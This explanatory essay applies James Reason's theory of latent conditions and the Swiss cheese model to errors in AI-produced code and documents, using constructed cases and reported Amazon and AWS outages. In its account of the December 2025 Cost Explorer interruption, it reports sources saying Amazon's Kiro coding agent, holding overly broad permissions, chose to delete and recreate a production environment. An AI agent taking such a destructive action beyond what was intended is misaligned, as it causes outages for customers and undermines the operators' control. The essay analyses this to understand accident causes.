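# Latent conditions: how dormant errors in AI-produced work could contribute to later accidents

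## Reason's theory of accidents and why it is applied to AI output

In safety research, a latent condition is a feature of a system that weakens a safeguard or invites errors, and that can lie dormant for years until some event activates it. The term comes from James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error and its role in disasters. He contrasted latent conditions with active failures, which are errors and rule violations at the point of operation that have an immediate harmful effect. For example, a pilot who pulls the wrong lever commits an active failure, while a wrong instruction in the emergency pages of the pilot's manual is a latent condition that may have no effect for a decade, until someone has to follow it.

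Reason wrote about people, but AI systems now produce code, records, procedures and analyses that people keep using long after the task is finished. Some of this output contains errors that nobody notices at the time. To judge whether such errors can contribute to accidents in the way Reason described, we need to know what he claimed and how good his evidence was.

### Active failures and latent failures

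Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, started from recent disasters, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Most of the systems involved had elaborate safety devices, and engineers had made many such technologies almost immune to any single failure. But Reason thought the layers of protection also made systems opaque to the people who ran them, and that cheap computing had left many operators with little to do except watch. He thought the greatest danger now came from the "insidious accumulation of delayed-action human failures", mostly in management and organisation, rather than from a broken component or one operator's slip.

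Reason divided the human contribution to accidents into two kinds. Active failures have an immediate adverse effect and generally come from front-line staff such as control room crews, train drivers and air traffic controllers. Latent failures, as he then called them, are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences lie dormant until they combine with a local trigger, which may be somebody's active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. A failure is latent if it was present well before anyone could have recognised that an accident had begun. Reason expected most latent failures to come from people far from the controls, including designers, high-level decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

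One of Reason's examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that vehicles boarded through large doors in the hull. It flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed that September.

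The crew had left harbour with the bow doors open, which Reason attributed to a bizarre combination of active failures. The crew were overworked and too few, and managers were pressing them to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover. The ship was also lying nose-down because of unsuitable docking facilities, which were the standing weakness, and an unusually high tide, which was the trigger. As Reason read the official inquiry, the people on board had inherited defects from poor design, conflicting goals, defective organisation and bad management decisions.

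On Reason's account, each cause of such an accident is necessary but none is sufficient. Closed bow doors would have kept the water out at any tide. A larger and better rested crew might have closed them. These claims are counterfactual, and nobody can test them by repeating the sailing with one thing changed, but they explain why Reason thought it a mistake to stop an investigation at the last person who touched the controls.

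### Resident pathogens

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", agents of disease that a body carries without falling ill until stress or some toxic exposure combines with them. Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze trace the comparison to his two years as a medical student in their history of his models, published in 2020 (Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*). Cancers and heart disease seldom have a single cause, and Reason held that accidents in well-defended systems do not either. He drew five assumptions from the analogy:

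1. The likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent failures in the system. Every system has some, and the more there are, the likelier it is that a given set of them will meet the triggers that complete an accident sequence.
2. Systems that are more complex, interactive, tightly coupled and opaque contain more latent failures. Simpler systems probably need fewer of them to produce an accident, because they have fewer defences.
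3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the greater the opportunity to create latent failures.
4. Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, although people could and should anticipate some. Latent failures, by contrast, are open to assessment in advance by anyone with adequate access and knowledge of the system.
5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to find and neutralise latent failures than to concentrate on preventing active ones.

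The first assumption is about the number of latent failures, and Reason gave no formula for it. Simple counting suggests why that number might matter more than it seems to. If an accident needs two latent failures to coincide, ten failures make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190. Most of those pairs would be harmless in any real system, so these counts don't give an accident rate. They show only that opportunities for an accident can grow faster than the number of failures.

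The fourth assumption matters most in practice. Reason's list of triggers includes the unusually low temperature on the night before the Challenger launch and a set of electrical tests at Chernobyl just before the annual maintenance shutdown. A safety engineer would have had to imagine each of these beforehand, along with what it would set off. But an inspector can find an undermanned crew on any ordinary day without guessing what will go wrong.

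Reason had doubts about his pathogen metaphor. He wrote that it was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were unacceptably vague. He also saw an awkward resemblance to accident proneness, an older theory that some people are by nature more likely to have accidents. That theory failed when researchers found that the membership of the group with the most accidents kept changing, and attempts to describe an accident-prone personality had little success. Reason conceded that the pathogen idea would fail too if people could identify latent failures only by working back from a particular accident. To avoid this, researchers would have to find general indicators of a system's health, something like a white blood cell count, and show that they track accidents across many kinds of system. Reason proposed this programme in the 1990 paper but did not carry it out.

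This is a serious gap. An unsuitable dock is clearly a latent failure once a ship has capsized, but a year earlier it would have been one of many imperfections on a list. The inspector would have needed a way to tell which ones mattered.

Reason proposed looking for sources of failure rather than individual failures. He divided any productive organisation into decision makers, line management, the preconditions of work (reliable equipment, a skilled and alert workforce), the work itself and the defences. The effects of a poor decision at the top take different forms as they pass down through the organisation. Deficient training can show up as high workload, ignorance of the system or low motivation. Undue time pressure can result from poor scheduling, bad procedures, inadequate training or maintenance failures. Because one cause can have many effects and one effect can have many causes, there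 is little hope of predicting the exact unsafe act that results.

Reason described the causes of accidents using the words type and token, and credited Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden with first applying them to accidents. A type is a general source of failure, such as poor training, and its tokens are the particular failures it produces. A token at one level can be a type at the next. For example, time pressure is a token of bad scheduling, and it is also a type whose tokens are the hurried acts of people on shift. Correcting a type could in principle remove a whole class of tokens. Reason called the opposite policy, in which managers work to stop the last unsafe act from happening again, "tokenism". He thought it futile because most unsafe acts are unforeseeable and some are quite bizarre.

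### The Swiss cheese model

Larouzee and Le Coze trace Reason's best-known picture, the Swiss cheese model, to an evening in 1987, when Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched their first accident model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. The planes came from the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth, which places several safeguards one behind another so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Rob Lee, then head of the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, suggested the comparison to cheese in the early 1990s. The famous version dates from 2000, when Reason simplified the model for doctors in *Human error*, a short article for the *British Medical Journal*.

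Each slice of cheese stands for a defence, which is any safeguard meant to stop an error from causing harm. Defences include engineered systems such as alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns, people like surgeons, pilots and control room operators, and procedures and administrative controls. Every slice has holes. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops whatever has come through. An accident becomes possible when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard can pass through all of them. Critics dispute how much this picture explains, and the picture does not show whether holes in different slices are independent of one another.

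Reason wrote that the holes in his model, unlike those in real cheese, are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", which readers who know only the drawing tend to miss. An operator's lapse opens a hole that usually closes soon, while a badly designed alarm leaves one open until somebody redesigns the alarm. A system can therefore run for years with the same lasting weaknesses and fail only when temporary ones line up with them, so a long record without accidents is rather weak evidence that the defences are sound.

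Reason argued that latent conditions can do harm in two ways. They can create workplaces that provoke errors, through understaffing, fatigue, time pressure or inadequate equipment. The Herald's overworked crew fits this description. They can also make lasting holes in the defences, such as unreliable alarms, unworkable procedures, and faults in design and construction. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even when people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

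A latent condition and an unusual circumstance can together be enough to cause an accident, even if no one on duty does anything wrong. In his 2000 article, Reason wrote that nearly every adverse event combines active failures and latent conditions. Larouzee and Le Coze show that by then he had studied reports on accidents such as Challenger and had added a second path to one of his diagrams, running directly from management decisions to the defences. In a 2008 book, he said explicitly that unsafe acts by front-line staff are common but not essential.

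Reason also changed his terms between the two papers. He wrote of "latent failures" in 1990, "latent errors" in 1993 and, from a 1997 book onwards, "latent conditions". Wreathall told Larouzée in a 2014 interview that he had advised the last change because a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. In 1990 Reason traced latent failures mainly to the errors of senior decision makers. By 2000 he held that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

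Suppose a shipping company correctly sizes its crews for its timetable. Two years later it adds a daily crossing for sound commercial reasons, and the crews are now too small for the work. An investigator who searches the files for a bad decision may not find one. Every organisation has to divide limited money, people and time between production and safety, so even good management will create some weaknesses of this kind. The newer term, "latent conditions", covers these weaknesses as well as plain mistakes.

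### Evidence from nuclear plants

In 1990, Reason cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that collects reports of significant events from its member utilities. INPO had analysed 180 such reports from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design, 7% to manufacturing, 3% to external causes and 5% to other or unknown causes. The table below shows INPO's further breakdown of the human performance problems, and the last column gives each as a share of all 387 causes.

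| Human performance problem | Share of this category | Share of all root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient procedures or documentation | 43% | about 22% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 18% | about 9% |
| Failure to follow procedures | 16% | about 8% |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 10% | about 5% |
| Miscommunication | 6% | about 3% |
| Deficient supervision | 3% | about 2% |
| Policy problems | 2% | about 1% |
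| Other | 2% | about 1% |

Reason concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made, a figure that combines human performance, design and manufacturing. He also concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, and that most of the rest began in maintenance or in decisions by managers and organisations. He cited two further studies that also found a large role for maintenance errors in nuclear plant events.

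The figures support Reason's view that most of the causes analysts named in these reports did not lie with the operators. They support the rest of his theory less well, because INPO sorted causes by kind and not by how long they had existed, so a man-made cause need not have been dormant. For example, a message misunderstood during the event would count as human performance, but it would not be a latent error. Reason does not explain how he reached 8%, but the number matches the row for failure to follow procedures. If the figure comes from there, an operator who erred for lack of training appears in the data as a training problem. Such classifications depend on how far back the analyst chooses to look, and Larouzee and Le Coze observe that deeper investigations tend to put more weight on latent factors.

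A more serious limitation is that INPO's analysis covered only plants where something had gone wrong. It could not show how many deficient procedures existed harmlessly in plants where nothing had. Without that count, the data cannot test Reason's first assumption, that accidents become more likely as the number of latent failures rises. There were also only about two root causes per event, fewer than Reason's references to a large number of causal factors might suggest, possibly because these were reportable events and not disasters. The sample covers one industry over two years.

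### AI systems and the work of designers and maintainers

Two of INPO's headings, design and deficient procedures or documentation, together account for about 55% of the root causes. Both describe finished work that is handed over to others who rely on it. AI systems now do a growing part of such work, which is the case for applying Reason's theory to their output. Reason had human failures in mind, but he defined a latent failure by its early presence and its dormancy, and neither requires a human author. A wrong threshold in control software will stay dormant until something triggers it, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. However, the causes of error he described, such as stress, fatigue and poor motivation, belong to human psychology, so AI errors have to be explained by other causes.

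In software, companies have published figures on how much of the work AI does. Google announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which human developers then reviewed. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Google also reported that developers working with AI agents had completed a complex code migration, a typical maintenance job, six times faster than a year before. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a higher share in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

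Both companies sell AI systems and produced their own figures. The figures also measure slightly different things, since Google's covers new code and Anthropic's covers code merged into the shared codebase. Neither can be applied to the wider industry, whose share nobody has measured. The nearest substitute is a survey by the software company Sonar, described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. None of these figures is about managers or regulators, whom Reason thought at least as capable of creating latent failures as any designer.

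The figures do indicate that the human job has changed. According to HotHardware, engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review work instead of typing code themselves. Reviewers are one of the defences in Reason's model, so the people who used to produce the code are now supposed to catch its errors. They also have more code to check. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain in productivity.

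By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code the company touches. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he also cited a one-third fall in code rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version of a program after a bug or another problem, as a sign that people were writing better code. He may be right, but the number of rollbacks doesn't reflect dormant errors, because developers roll back code when they notice something wrong with it, and a dormant error has not yet caused a noticeable problem.

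## When an AI error counts as a latent condition

An AI system can make a mistake that does damage within a minute, or one that sits unnoticed in a company's software for years. It can also leave a lasting weakness behind without making any mistake at all. A test for telling these situations apart follows from Reason's definitions. Something that an AI system produces is a latent condition if:

1. it outlasts the task that produced it;
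2. it has no visible effect in ordinary use;
3. it weakens a defence, or can contribute to harm under some later circumstance.

The first part excludes advice that somebody uses once and forgets. If that person copies the advice into a manual, the copy remains and may qualify.

The second part concerns a feature's effects, not whether anyone knows about it. Reason held that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, so a weakness is still latent after an inspector writes it down. Ordinary use differs from place to place. A currency converter that fails on amounts above a million could run for years without trouble in a corner shop, but a bank would notice the problem on the first morning.

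The third part is the hardest to apply, because one can imagine almost any feature contributing to some disaster. To keep this part useful, whoever applies the test should be able to name the defence that the feature weakens, or describe the circumstance and the steps that lead from it to harm. A misspelt comment in a program lasts for years and has no visible effect, but it normally fails this part because no such steps exist. The test also gives no probabilities, so a feature that qualifies as a latent condition is not necessarily worth worrying about.

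### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists describe this process with three terms that people tend to mix up in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until some input or condition makes it produce an error, and then it is active.

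Suppose a warehouse program stores its stock count in a field that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The small field is the fault, and it stays dormant until the stock exceeds that limit. The count then flips to a large negative number, which is an error. If the program then orders goods that nobody needs, that is a failure. But if a clerk recounts the shelves and enters the correct figure before the program places the order, the error disappears without causing a failure.

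Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors end as harmlessly as that one. The system may have redundancy, intended or not, or it may never use the part of its state that is wrong. When an error does cause one component to fail, the failure acts as an external fault on the next component, and the sequence can start again there.

Most of Reason's terms have a rough equivalent in this vocabulary:

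| Term in accident theory | Nearest term in dependable computing |
|---|---|
| Latent defect | Dormant fault inside the system |
| Trigger | Activation pattern |
| Operator's active failure | External fault, from a person's interaction with the system |
| Standing weakness that lets an operator's mistake do harm | Vulnerability |

The phrase "latent error" can confuse people who read both literatures because it has a different meaning in each. In dependable computing, it means an error that is present but undetected, so the fault behind it has already become active. Reason used the phrase for weaknesses that were still dormant, before he settled on "latent conditions".

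The last row of the table matters for the Amazon incidents below. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability. On this view, when one person's mistake brings down a service, there is always an existing vulnerability to look for as well.

The taxonomy predates AI coding agents and sorts faults by whether they have natural or human causes. But it lists software tools among the things in a developer's surroundings that can introduce faults into a system, and an AI coding assistant can reasonably be counted as one. A fault from such a tool is dormant or active by the same criteria as any other fault.

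### Technical debt, known bugs and planted flaws

Software developers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that make a program harder to change later. Technical debt slows changes and requires awkward workarounds whenever developers work on the program, whereas a latent defect has no effect until something triggers it. The two can overlap. Avižienis and colleagues describe faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, usually as a trade-off to preserve performance or save money. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has failed. A team may therefore know that it took a shortcut without knowing about the defect that came with it.

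A known bug that nobody has fixed is still latent if it is dormant, but one that users run into every week fails the second part of the test. Knowing about a dormant bug helps people only if they can avoid its trigger. For example, makers of microprocessors publish lists of "errata", design faults found after production began, and typically keep adding to them for as long as a processor is in use. An engineer who has read the list can write software that avoids the fault. Another engineer who reuses the processor ten years later without the list is no better off than if nobody had ever found the fault.

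Deliberately planted flaws can pass all three parts of the test, but they are better left to the study of sabotage because Reason's theory is about accidents. A logic bomb, for example, is malicious code that somebody hides in a program to run at a chosen time or under a chosen condition, and its author can choose the worst possible moment. Nobody chooses the trigger of an accidental defect, so any estimate of how often accidental defects cause harm would be useless for planted ones.

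The boundary is somewhat blurred because an attacker can also exploit an accidental defect. Avižienis and colleagues classify the programming mistake as a non-malicious fault and the attack as a separate, malicious one. So if an AI system carelessly leaves out a check on the length of an input, it has created a latent defect, even if a criminal eventually triggers it.

### Four constructed cases

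Suppose an AI system writes the code that a shop's website uses to contact a payment service. If a request fails, the code waits one second and tries again, up to five times. This works well on an ordinary day, when only an occasional request fails and the next attempt succeeds. The payment service can handle 1,500 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. One busy afternoon it slows down so much that every request times out. The website keeps sending 1,000 new requests a second and also repeats the failed ones, so the service receives up to 6,000 a second and cannot recover.

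This is a latent defect because the code outlasts the task, it looks fine in ordinary use, and anyone can describe the steps from a slowdown to a collapse. The retries were a defence against brief interruptions, but they make longer ones worse. Ordinary testing could easily miss the defect. Avižienis and colleagues class conditions that arise only above a certain load as "elusive" faults, meaning that engineers cannot reliably reproduce them, and they think most of the faults left in large and complex software are elusive.

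**A design can be right until its assumptions stop being true.** An AI system designs a nightly backup for a company in Paris. The backup copies the records one table at a time between one and five in the morning, which is safe because nobody changes anything at that hour. Two years later the company opens an office in Tokyo, where those hours fall during the working day. From then on, the backup may contain an order from before a change and the matching payment from after it. Nobody notices, because the backup finishes every night without reporting an error. The trigger is a disk failure. When the company tries to restore its records, it finds that they contradict one another.

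The AI system made no error here, and the backup did exactly what the company had asked for, but it is still a latent condition because it weakens a defence. It seems better to date the condition from the opening of the Tokyo office than from the backup's first night. Read literally, the third part of the test covers the backup from that first night, since a later circumstance could always make it unsafe. But every design rests on assumptions, so on that reading every design would be a latent condition and the term would be useless.

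The one exception is when the AI system never recorded that the backup depends on a quiet night. The missing note is then a latent condition from the start, because it weakens whatever check the company makes before opening a new office.

**A wrong answer that somebody acts on at once** fails the first two parts of the test. For example, a technician at a waterworks asks an AI assistant which valve to close before a repair. The assistant names the wrong one, the technician closes it, and part of the town loses its water within a minute. In Reason's terms, closing the valve is an active failure by the technician, prompted by the assistant's wrong answer.

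There may still be a latent condition in how the waterworks uses the assistant. If it lets technicians act on the assistant's answers without checking the plans, that practice removed a defence long before the repair and caused no trouble as long as the answers were right. An investigator who looked only for faulty AI output would miss it.

Suppose a model tends to write code that catches every error and continues without reporting it. (This is only an illustration, and which kinds of error models really make is an empirical question.) After using the model for a year, a company has 400 places in its software where this happens. In Reason's terms, the tendency is a type, meaning a general source of failure, and the 400 places are its tokens.

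Each token has to pass the test separately, because a silent error in the code that raises an alarm weakens a defence, but one in a script that somebody ran once and deleted is harmless. The habit is a standing feature of how the company produces software, so it counts as a latent condition one level up. If the model's developer corrects the habit in the next version, the company stops acquiring new tokens, but the 400 old ones remain until somebody finds them. Reason's advice to correct types therefore works better for future output than for past output.

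### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

Real incidents are harder to classify, because the people who know most about them may disagree about what happened or have reasons to stress one cause over another. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was responsible.

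GeekWire, a technology news site, reported both sides. Four people familiar with the matter had told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

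Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the interruption was brief, that it affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It also said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack, another technology site, that the engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

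Some of the dispute is about scale. The affected region was in mainland China, and Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that "one of 39 regions" does not convey that the tool had gone down for AWS's entire Chinese partition. The newspaper also attributed a second outage to AI tools at AWS. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

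The accounts of the cause conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but not that Kiro deleted the environment. A fault is whatever somebody judges the cause to be, so two people can agree on every event in a sequence and still name different faults.

By this test, the latent condition in these accounts was in the permissions. An overly broad role persists from one task to the next, has no visible effect during ordinary work, and removes a barrier that would stop a destructive command. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a configuration fault, meaning a wrong setting, and also a vulnerability. The deletion was the active failure, and if the newspaper's sources are right, an AI agent carried it out. Amazon has not said how long the role had been too broad. If somebody had set it up that same morning, there was hardly any dormant period, and the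 word "latent" would barely apply.

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the same problem is right about the permissions but less convincing about the deletion. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have been much less inclined to choose that as a fix. Nobody outside Amazon can say how much less. If engineers did hold such roles for years without incident, the roles resemble the Paris backup in that they were tolerable on the assumption that a cautious person would be using them, which stopped being true when the company gave the work to an agent.

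Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This review is a new defence against a bad command from any source, although The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### The retail incidents of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector during the outages, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

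The newspaper had obtained an internal briefing for a meeting about the outages. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes it as also mentioning new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or trying to avoid embarrassment, and no public evidence shows which.

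In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that the outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It also said that the Financial Times had since corrected some of its assertions.

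Both accounts could be accurate. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote no code. Amazon's statement also covers only outages within about a week, while the briefing described a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's denial therefore leaves the claim about the longer trend largely unanswered.

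According to NDTV, which drew on Business Insider's reporting of internal documents, a disruption on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. This is probably the incident with the outdated wiki, though neither Amazon nor NDTV says so explicitly. Another 6.3 million orders were reportedly lost in an outage on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. The reports do not attribute that outage to AI.

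If Amazon's account is right, the incident involved at least two latent conditions, and the AI tool created neither. One was an outdated wiki page. It had presumably once been correct, but it stayed online after it went out of date, harmless while nobody relied on it but able to mislead anyone who did. The other was the weakness that let one engineer's mistake spread so widely. Quinn reads the incident in much the same way, as stale documents combined with too few safeguards. The engineer's action was the active failure. The AI tool passed on the old information, and because Amazon says the tool "inferred" the advice, it may have added a mistake of its own.

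So "unrelated to AI" is too strong. Reason holds that each cause in such a sequence is necessary but not sufficient, and this engineer presumably would not have made this mistake without the bad advice. The tool may also have made the old page more dangerous. An engineer who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, but an assistant's answer may not show how old its information is. Amazon has not published enough detail to show whether that happened here.

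The dispute extends to what Amazon did next. The Decoder relayed the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied in its statement that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and a spokesperson also denied the senior sign-off requirement to Fortune, which published Rogelberg's article. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* also reports the denial.

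However, the internal documents that NDTV describes contain new approval rules. For 90 days, engineers working on roughly 335 of the most critical retail systems had to have two people review their work before making any change and use a documentation and approval tool. As reported, these rules cover code from any source, so Amazon can deny having a rule aimed at AI even though engineers who use AI on those systems face the same stricter review as everyone else. Rogelberg describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, presented the senior sign-off rule as something the meeting would help put in place. It may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, and no public evidence shows that it took effect.

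On the published facts, neither Amazon incident involved a dormant defect written by an AI system. In both, the lasting weaknesses were in permissions, documents and safeguards, and the AI tool contributed at the moment of action. Some of the "Gen-AI assisted changes" in the briefing might have run without trouble for weeks before they failed, which would make them latent defects like the retry code. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each change went live and when it first caused trouble, and Amazon has released neither date.

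## How a dormant defect meets a trigger

Amazon has published far more about an earlier outage, which disrupted AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) attributes the outage to a "latent defect" and explains, almost minute by minute, how an unusual delay triggered the defect. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the outage stopped the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming.

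### The stale check

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program must first look up a numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. DynamoDB's name points to hundreds of load balancers, which distribute the traffic. AWS changes them so often that it uses software to maintain the address records.

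This software has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Enactors then apply the plans. AWS runs three Enactors in separate locations, all doing the same work, so that the others can carry on if one fails. Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, normally fast enough that the result of the check is still true when it finishes.

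On the night of 19 October, it took much longer:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the last one, and started on the list. It then ran into long delays and had to retry several addresses.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor finished and began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
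4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and applied its old plan there, overwriting the newer one. Its check did not prevent this because the result was by now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the plan in force. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, this left the address record empty.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB now received no address, so they could not connect.

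The Enactors should have repaired the record within moments by installing the next plan, but none of them could. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. When an Enactor installs a plan, it also saves a pointer to the plan it is replacing, so that operators can restore the old one. If either change fails, neither takes effect. Because the plan in force no longer existed, the pointer had nothing to point to, and every later update failed. Engineers traced the outage to the DNS records by 12:38 am and restored them by hand at 2:25 am.

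Howard also explained the unusual delay. Only one Enactor at a time may change an address, and an Enactor that finds the address locked waits before it tries again. Engineers expected all three to find it locked about equally often. That night, one of them found it locked several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait. This run of bad luck was the trigger, and every part of the system was working at the time.

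Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about Howard's talk, points out that AWS had added all five mechanisms involved in the incident to make the system more reliable: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the pointer for going back. This fits Reason's assumption that complex, interactive systems contain more latent failures. But the mechanisms may have prevented other outages, so the case doesn't show that AWS would have done better without them.

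AWS has not said how old the defect was. After the outage, its engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. Small code changes in the years after that design had introduced the defect. AWS ran the same software in every region, so the defect was dormant in all the other regions that night. Engineers switched the automation off worldwide about six hours after the outage began and had a corrected version running in all regions by 28 October.

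### From the database to server launches and load balancing

DynamoDB was working again in less than three hours. The wider outage lasted almost twelve hours longer, because the interruption and the recovery from it triggered other weaknesses.

The first was in EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on every physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but AWS cannot start a new one on a machine without a lease.

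At 2:25 am, the management program began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many machines that renewals timed out before finishing, and the program then added more attempts to its queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The shop website's retries in the constructed case above fail in much the same way. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management computers, which emptied the queues. All the machines had leases again by 5:28.

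A second program then had to send network settings to the new servers, but it had a backlog of changes from the previous hours. From 6:21, servers started without a working network connection because their settings arrived late.

This caused false results in the load balancing service's health checks, a defence that takes faulty equipment out of use. The checking system was putting new servers into service before their settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed its checks, and AWS's software kept removing it and bringing it back. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took even more capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36, but to do so they had to switch off the failover, which was also a defence.

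Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The Support Center had moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem that holds account information was sending it invalid responses. AWS had built a bypass for when that subsystem failed to respond successfully, but not for when it returned invalid responses.

AWS uses the word "latent" only for the DNS software defect. The table also applies Reason's distinction to the later stages, which is an interpretation of the events AWS describes.

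| Stage | Latent condition | Trigger | Failed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address plans | An Enactor checks the age of a plan only once, before it starts | One Enactor falls far behind while another begins a clean-up | The age check, whose result was out of date |
| Automatic repair | Updates fail if the plan in force no longer exists | The clean-up deletes that plan | Three independent Enactors, none of which could install a new plan |
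| Server launches | Lease renewals time out when too many machines need one at once | DynamoDB returns after more than two and a half hours | Repeated attempts, which added to the queue |
| Network settings | The program accepts work without regard to the length of its queue | A backlog of delayed changes arrives | Existing limits on incoming work, which AWS has promised to improve |
| Load balancing | New servers enter service before their network settings arrive | The settings arrive late | Health checks and failover, which removed working capacity |
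| Support Center | The bypass covers failed responses but not invalid ones | The account subsystem sends invalid responses | The bypass |

Each trigger in the second through fifth rows results from the row above, as in the chain of faults that Avižienis and colleagues described.

AWS's report never mentions AI, so the outage is not evidence of how often AI systems write such defects. It is relevant here because the report describes the mechanism in much more detail than the published accounts of the two Amazon incidents that did involve AI tools.

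During the investigation, Howard's team used the AI assistant Amazon Q to search megabytes of logs. It reported a first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, although the outage had begun at 6:48. It had found an effect rather than the cause, but this narrowed the search enough for the engineers to work out the exact sequence of events.

### Ariane 5: sound code on a different rocket

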